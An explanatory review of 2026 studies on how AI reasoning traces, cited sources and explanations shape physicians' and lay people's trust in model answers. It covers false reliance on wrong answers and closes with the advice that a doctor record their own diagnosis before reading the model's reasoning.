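Doctors interviewed for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) were unlikely to adopt a model's conclusion in a high-risk case without a transparent justification. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared reasoning by OpenAI's o3 with and without tools such as literature search, and preferred the version with tools in 84.1% of 315 cases. They were more willing to adopt an answer when they trusted its reasoning, but they also ranked some wrong answers highest.

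In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that text that reads like human reasoning makes a model seem to understand the problem. Readers who already think of computers as objective may then treat the model as an expert and stop weighing the evidence themselves. Even a faithful explanation of a wrong answer might not lead the reader to reject that answer. They recommend discouraging explanations for users altogether, which goes further than the evidence from doctors supports.

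Supporting sources can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians answers from a retrieval system with citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but some gave up correct answers when the system was wrong. There were 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians who judged that none of the citations supported the system's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 of these decisions, while those who found at least one citation supportive kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

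Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so this large difference may not be due to the citations alone. A physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more willing to accept its sources.

Wrong advice can mislead experts even when it comes without reasoning. In a mammography study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Persuasive reasoning can add to this effect, but removing the reasoning would not eliminate it.

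Asking for arguments on both sides may help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 lay participants difficult science and maths problems with a model's answers, half of them wrong. The published rates imply the following:

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
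| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but the traces increased acceptance almost entirely for correct answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers only when they saw the arguments for and against, and with 25 people per group, that reduction could be chance.

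In the skin disease study, even physicians deferred more to the advice when they saw it before forming their own opinion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that this effect was particularly strong with written explanations. A doctor who wants to use the model's reasoning as a check should therefore write down their own diagnosis first.
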